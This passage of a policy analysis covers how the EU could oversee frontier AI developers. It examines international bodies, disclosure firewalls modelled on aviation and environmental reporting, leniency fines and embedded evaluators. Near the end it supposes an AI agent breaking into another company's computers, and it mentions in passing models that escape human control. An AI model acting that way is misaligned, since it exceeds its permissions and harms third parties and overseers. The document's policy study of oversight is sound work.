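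### One European voice or several

A single European representative could bargain better with developers. Europe's best offer to a developer is access to 450 million consumers, which no member state can offer alone. If France, Germany and the EU each ask for access to the same model, the developer can choose whichever sets the easiest terms and tell the others that Europe already has access. Three separate teams would also compete for the few people able to test the most advanced models.

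Smaller countries have a particular interest in a common approach. Most member states don't have an institute in the Network and may never be able to afford one like INESIA, so they depend on the AI Office to find dangers that affect them. If France shared a warning only with its own hospitals, hospitals in Malta wouldn't benefit from it.

National bodies can do things the AI Office can't. They can draw on their own intelligence services, and foreign services may share secrets with a government they have worked with for decades that they wouldn't share with the Commission. National bodies also add staff and language skills. The second joint exercise depended on native speakers to notice odd or partly harmful answers, and a test in all 24 official EU languages would need many more of them. A developer that won't show an unreleased model to an enforcer might still show it to INESIA.

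That last argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as Germany's experience with Mythos shows. The security argument is stronger, because the treaties leave security work to the member states anyway. It makes sense for the Commission alone to negotiate anything that affects developers' legal duties, and for national institutes to join it in testing. Having two European members in the Network does little harm as long as members don't vote. It would be harder to justify in a body that made decisions, where other countries might ask why Europe should have two votes.

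Other international organisations have found ways to include both the EU and its member states. The EU joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1991 alongside its member states. Before each meeting, they declare who is responsible for each item, and either the EU votes on behalf of its states or the states vote themselves. A similar rule for AI could make the Commission responsible for items on developers' duties and the states responsible for items on national security, though the two would often overlap.

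### Proposals for an international body in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments began to discuss a body stronger than the Network. On 21 September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal followed that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

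The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models reach certain capability levels. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

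The comparison with the IAEA is useful mainly for thinking about verification. IAEA inspectors check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, and they can weigh and count that material. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy in secret, so inspectors would probably have to watch the large data centres where companies train models, or test the models themselves. Either would require the cooperation of the countries where the developers are based.

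The appeal's first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the EU, but not the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Only five of the Network's ten members signed, and the governments that run UK AISI and CAISI did not.

None of the EU member states that signed belongs to the Network. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission and Friedrich Merz for Germany, together with the leaders of seven other member states. France, the only EU state in the Network, did not sign and was pursuing its own proposal through the G7 at the time. On 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies backed a declaration in Paris, promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about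 serious incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland also backed the Paris declaration, so the two efforts are not necessarily rivals.

Von der Leyen's signature commits the EU to little, but it is slightly awkward. She called for mandatory testing before release, while the AI Act gives the Commission no explicit power to test a new model at that stage. The request for a new institution is also addressed to UN member states, and the EU is only an observer at the UN. If treaty negotiations began, the Council would have to authorise the EU's part in them, and the member states would probably join in their own right because the subject also involves national security.

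Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed something less ambitious in form, a "global technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The Financial Stability Board monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. It can't order countries to do anything, but its members include national bank regulators, which can put its recommendations into practice.

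This model would suit the AI Office better than the Network does. The Office would be an ordinary member of a board of regulators, where institutes without enforcement powers would be the exception. Representing both the EU and its member states would also have a precedent, since the Commission and the European Central Bank sit on the Financial Stability Board alongside several EU states.

But Canada seems to want the new board to do more than the Financial Stability Board, its template, which doesn't inspect individual banks. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, said the new board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. If the board tested models itself, it would need technical staff, secure computers and access from developers. Like national governments, it would also have to choose between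 compelling companies and persuading them.

The EU has been friendly towards the idea without adopting it. Von der Leyen said that Europe would work with Canada and other countries on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security. Uuk reports that in November the open letter signed by Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back the Canadian board. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon told reporters on 3 December that the matter had become more urgent. He did not directly answer whether the board would be created, and said only that Canada was working with its allies.

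## Separating voluntary disclosure from enforcement

The Commission can use what a developer tells the AI Office to justify fining that developer. A firewall like the one American aviation has had for half a century would prevent this. It would either keep voluntary disclosures away from the officials who punish companies or forbid those officials to use them.

### How American pilots report mistakes

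The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who misreads an instruction has good reason not to tell it, even if a report could warn other crews. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, traces the US system for reporting aviation safety problems to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation weren't sharing enough information. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it.

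The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure. The pilot sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes everything in the report that could identify anyone. It passes urgent warnings to the FAA only after these steps. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it from using them to enforce the general flight rules.

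The FAA may still learn of the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
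- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies below the assigned altitude on 1 March and sends a report on 8 March. If a controller has told the FAA about the mistake, the pilot can show the FAA the stamped strip from the report and keep flying. The FAA could suspend the licence of a pilot who knew of the mistake but waited until 15 March to report it, or of one who flew low on purpose.

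Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards them, without removing the names, to the FAA and to either the Department of Justice or the national accident investigators.

NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, or at least 30,000 a year on average. AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver. The total therefore shows that the offer attracts pilots, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the offer has prevented or how many mistakes pilots still don't report. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

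The waiver is less secure than the ban on using reports, because the waiver is only FAA policy and the ban is in a regulation. When the FAA proposed changes to the system in 1979, critics warned Congress that removing the immunity would harm safety.

### The EU's protected duty to report

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, protects people who report aviation incidents, even though it requires many of them to report. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic staff and ground handlers have 72 hours to report any incident on an official list, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Voluntary systems collect reports of other hazards.

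Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Subject to national criminal law, member states must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin for another reason, nobody may use the report against the person who made it or anyone mentioned in it. These last two protections don't cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

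Unlike the American system, this one lets a country's aviation authority collect the reports itself, without a separate body, as long as it handles them independently and tries to prevent their use for other purposes. The authority can still act on what it learns. If a mechanic reports fitting the wrong part, it can have the airline replace the part without punishing the mechanic.

The AI Office could offer developers a similar deal, in which they must report and repair a weakness but don't pay a fine for it. But the aviation rules mostly protect individual employees, who have much less to gain from abusing such an offer than a company does.

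### When enforcement increases disclosure

Companies may also disclose more when they expect the regulator to catch them. The best evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose Audit Policy reduces or waives fines for companies that find, report and correct their own environmental violations. Since 1995, more than 10,000 organisations have reported violations at nearly 28,000 sites, according to the National Law Review.

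Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a comprehensive data set on the policy to study how enforcement affects a company's decision to report itself. Sites were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, if the EPA had selected them for closer scrutiny, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The threat of punishment and protection from it therefore seem to work together. The link with inspections doesn't prove that inspections cause disclosure, since a site with many problems may attract inspectors and also have more to report.

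*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but whose violations became known anyway. The choice of comparison group may explain the result. Regulators often discover violations through inspections, so the second group had probably been inspected more than most companies, which could hide the effect of inspections on disclosure.

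The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of their value. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that regulators found, and questioned the EPA's claim that its policy was a success. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. A company might disclose a missing form to distract inspectors from a more serious violation, such as a leaking pipe. An AI developer could similarly tell the AI Office about a late document without disclosing a jailbreak.

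Later work was more favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from companies that had reported their own violations. Those that also committed to checking their own operations then improved their compliance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified.

How much immunity a company gets also matters. Guerrero and Innes studied the effects of US states' self-audit laws, using industry data from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent it.

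### Would this work for a few large developers?

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If a report describes what a new model can do, officials will probably guess which company made it. An AI firewall would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on rules about how officials may use a report, as the EU does in aviation.

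Individual employees are easier to protect than companies. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets an engineer report a problem and answer follow-up questions without giving a name, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The tool resembles NASA's system in this respect, but it does not help a company that wants to report its own weakness.

The American conditions would also exclude many of the most important cases. A pilot's mistake is usually over by the time the pilot reports it, but a weakness in a model's safeguards can remain for months. A developer that knew about the weakness when it released the model could hardly call the release inadvertent. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would presumably count as an accident, which the pilots' waiver doesn't cover.

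The EPA evidence comes from thousands of sites with fairly well-defined duties, and from an agency with a long record of inspections and penalties. The AI Office supervises far fewer companies, under a law that is often unclear about what counts as a breach, and it has no public record of fining any of them. The results support the general idea that a credible threat encourages disclosure, but they don't show how OpenAI or Google would respond to one more evaluation. With so few companies to supervise, however, the AI Office could get to know each one far better than the EPA knows a typical factory.

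### Does the AI Act permit a firewall?

If a developer volunteers information, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act don't stop the AI Office from using it as evidence against the developer. The Act also doesn't appear to have a rule like Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, under which the Commission may use information from a competition investigation only for the purpose for which it was acquired. Even with such a rule, the AI Office could use a developer's model report to prove a breach of the Act, because developers send these reports so that the Office can check whether they comply. The rule would mainly stop the Commission from using the report against the same company under another law.

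Even competition law doesn't require officials to ignore what they have read. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission couldn't use documents from an inspection as evidence on an unrelated matter, but could open a new investigation and obtain them again. Similarly, an AI Office official who read about a weakness in a protected report would know what to ask for in a formal request. NASA avoids this problem because the FAA never sees the original report.

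Developers do have some protection when they answer formal requests. In *Orkem*, another case from 1989, the Court held that the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but can't force it to admit an infringement. The same limit would probably apply to requests under the AI Act, but it doesn't protect a company that volunteers an admission.

The Act doesn't prevent the Commission from creating a firewall, however. Article 101 allows fines without requiring them, so the Commission could publish a notice on when it will reduce or waive them. It already has such a notice for cartels, which offers full immunity to the first member that comes forward with good enough evidence and reduced fines to later ones. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own infringement, but Article 101 doesn't list this among the factors for fines on model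 developers. The Commission could probably still consider it, since fines have to be proportionate.

A later Commission could withdraw a notice, as the FAA could withdraw its waiver, and the notice wouldn't bind national courts or prosecutors. The Commission also couldn't reasonably promise to ignore a dangerous model. A firm ban on using reports as evidence would be more secure in legislation, as it is in aviation.

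### Separate units inside the AI Office

The easiest option would be a firewall between the AI Office's safety and compliance units, which are already separate. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the safety unit's first recruits came from RAND, the University of Oxford, Google and UK AISI, so at least one of them had worked at a voluntary evaluator.

The AI Office's units divide the work by expertise, and no published rule stops the safety unit from passing what it learns to the compliance unit. Both units have the same director, and the Commission decides on fines. South Korea's ministry has a similar problem with the institute it oversees.

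An effective barrier between the AI Office's safety and compliance units would need separate files and a written rule on what information may pass between them. The Office would keep its technical knowledge in-house and learn of some problems earlier. But the compliance unit needs technical experts to understand its evidence, and would have to hire its own if the safety unit's experts couldn't help. A second team would be hard to recruit. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements, while leading AI companies may pay technical staff millions. Developers might still withhold information, because they couldn't check whether officials who work near each other were following the rule.

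### Testing by another body

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could collect voluntary disclosures from AI developers, at least about cyber-attacks, much as NASA collects safety reports for US aviation separately from the regulator. Developers have already given ENISA access to their models, and it can't fine them. It would need a published agreement with the AI Office that let it pass on urgent warnings but withhold the detailed results. Without one, a developer has to assume that ENISA will share everything, because it supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. ENISA has no special knowledge of biological weapons or of models that escape human control.

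The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, covers a wider range of subjects. But it and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so a developer may see little difference between disclosing information to the Centre's scientists and disclosing it to the AI Office.

Outside experts would improve the AI Office's evaluations by bringing skills it lacks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that a research organisation would lead work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But if the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, they report to the Commission, so the developer has no more reason to be open with them than with officials.

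A separate European institute would be the closest equivalent to UK AISI. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays a POLITICO report. They may have meant independence from other countries more than from the Commission.

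A separate institute could promise developers confidentiality in its own name and would probably find it easier to work with the other institutes. It would also compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists, and the EU would have to pay for it and would need time to set it up. The AI Office would learn only what the institute's agreements allowed, and developers could refuse access. The Commission would therefore have to keep its own power to evaluate models, and enough staff to use it.

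### Smaller fines for companies that report themselves

The Commission could also leave the AI Office as it is and offer smaller fines to developers that report their own breaches. Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, has broken a rule and would be fined €200 million if the Commission found out. If the chance of this is 10%, Norvane's expected fine for staying silent is €20 million. With a 50% discount for reporting itself, it would pay €100 million for certain, so it stays silent. Reporting would be cheaper only if the discount exceeded 90%, which is Norvane's chance of not being caught.

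A 95% discount would work, because Norvane would pay only €10 million. But breaking the rule would cost it half as much as before. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that such discounts can do more harm than good when deterrence is already weak, because they make misconduct more profitable. The EPA limits this problem by reserving the right to collect whatever a company saved by breaking the rules.

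If the chance of discovery rose to 60%, Norvane's expected fine for staying silent would be €120 million, and a 50% discount would be enough to make disclosure cheaper. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies report themselves more often after an inspection. An AI Office that rarely tests models would have to waive almost the whole fine to get companies to report themselves.

Leniency works best against groups. *Ordered Leniency* describes an experiment in which participants who had caused harm together reported it promptly when early cooperators got smaller penalties. Members of a cartel behave this way because each fears that another will confess first. A developer that hides a weakness usually has no partner to fear, although an employee with access to the whistleblower tool might have a similar effect.

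Smaller fines also don't help a developer whose main worry is an order to change its model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The Commission can't sensibly waive such orders, since it wants the information so that dangerous weaknesses can be found and repaired. Some developers will therefore withhold information no matter how much the Commission reduces fines.

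### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to place evaluators inside the companies, where they can observe directly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive has called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, using the FAA as his example. The FAA is a good comparison for inspections before release, but it still needed NASA's help to learn about pilots' mistakes.

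Martino Lena points out that Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in September 2026, days after the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers can notice doubts that nobody has written down and that a request for documents would miss. Engineers may speak freely to someone who can't fine their employer. But the company could end the arrangement or choose evaluators it expects to be lenient. Martino Lena adds that more experts won't settle what counts as a good evaluation if those experts still use the developer's standards.

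The AI Office benefits from these pledges only if it learns what the evaluators find. If Anthropic's evaluators sign strict confidentiality agreements, the Office may learn very little, because the Code of Practice allows a company to omit external evaluators' reports from its model report when such agreements cover them.

In an informal paper published in October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work in developers' laboratories while models are being built and tested. The experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or halt a model's development, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, argued that companies' voluntary pledges weren't enough. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept the experts' presence, and Calea Europeană adds that Hungary wants the experts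 vetted in advance and security-cleared.

Placing EU evaluators inside AI companies would fill the AI Act's clearest gap by letting the EU see new models while developers can still change them. It would also pose the greatest risk to candour. An engineer who knows that the evaluator at the next desk can stop the project may discuss an awkward result only in private, and managers may leave evaluators out of meetings. Although the evaluators would see more of the company than any official does now, the company would have more reason to control what they saw.

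The AI Act doesn't let the Commission station people at a developer, so compulsory on-site teams would need a new law or an international agreement. Most of the leading developers are American, and after the export controls of June 2026, the US government seems very unlikely to accept an EU team in California with the power to halt an American company's work.

The EU could have more success with evaluators who have no enforcement powers. These evaluators could report ordinary weaknesses to the developer first and give it a fixed time to repair them, without sending the details to the AI Office. Serious incidents would be an exception, as crimes and accidents are in NASA's system. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, the evaluators would have to tell the AI Office at once and name the developer.
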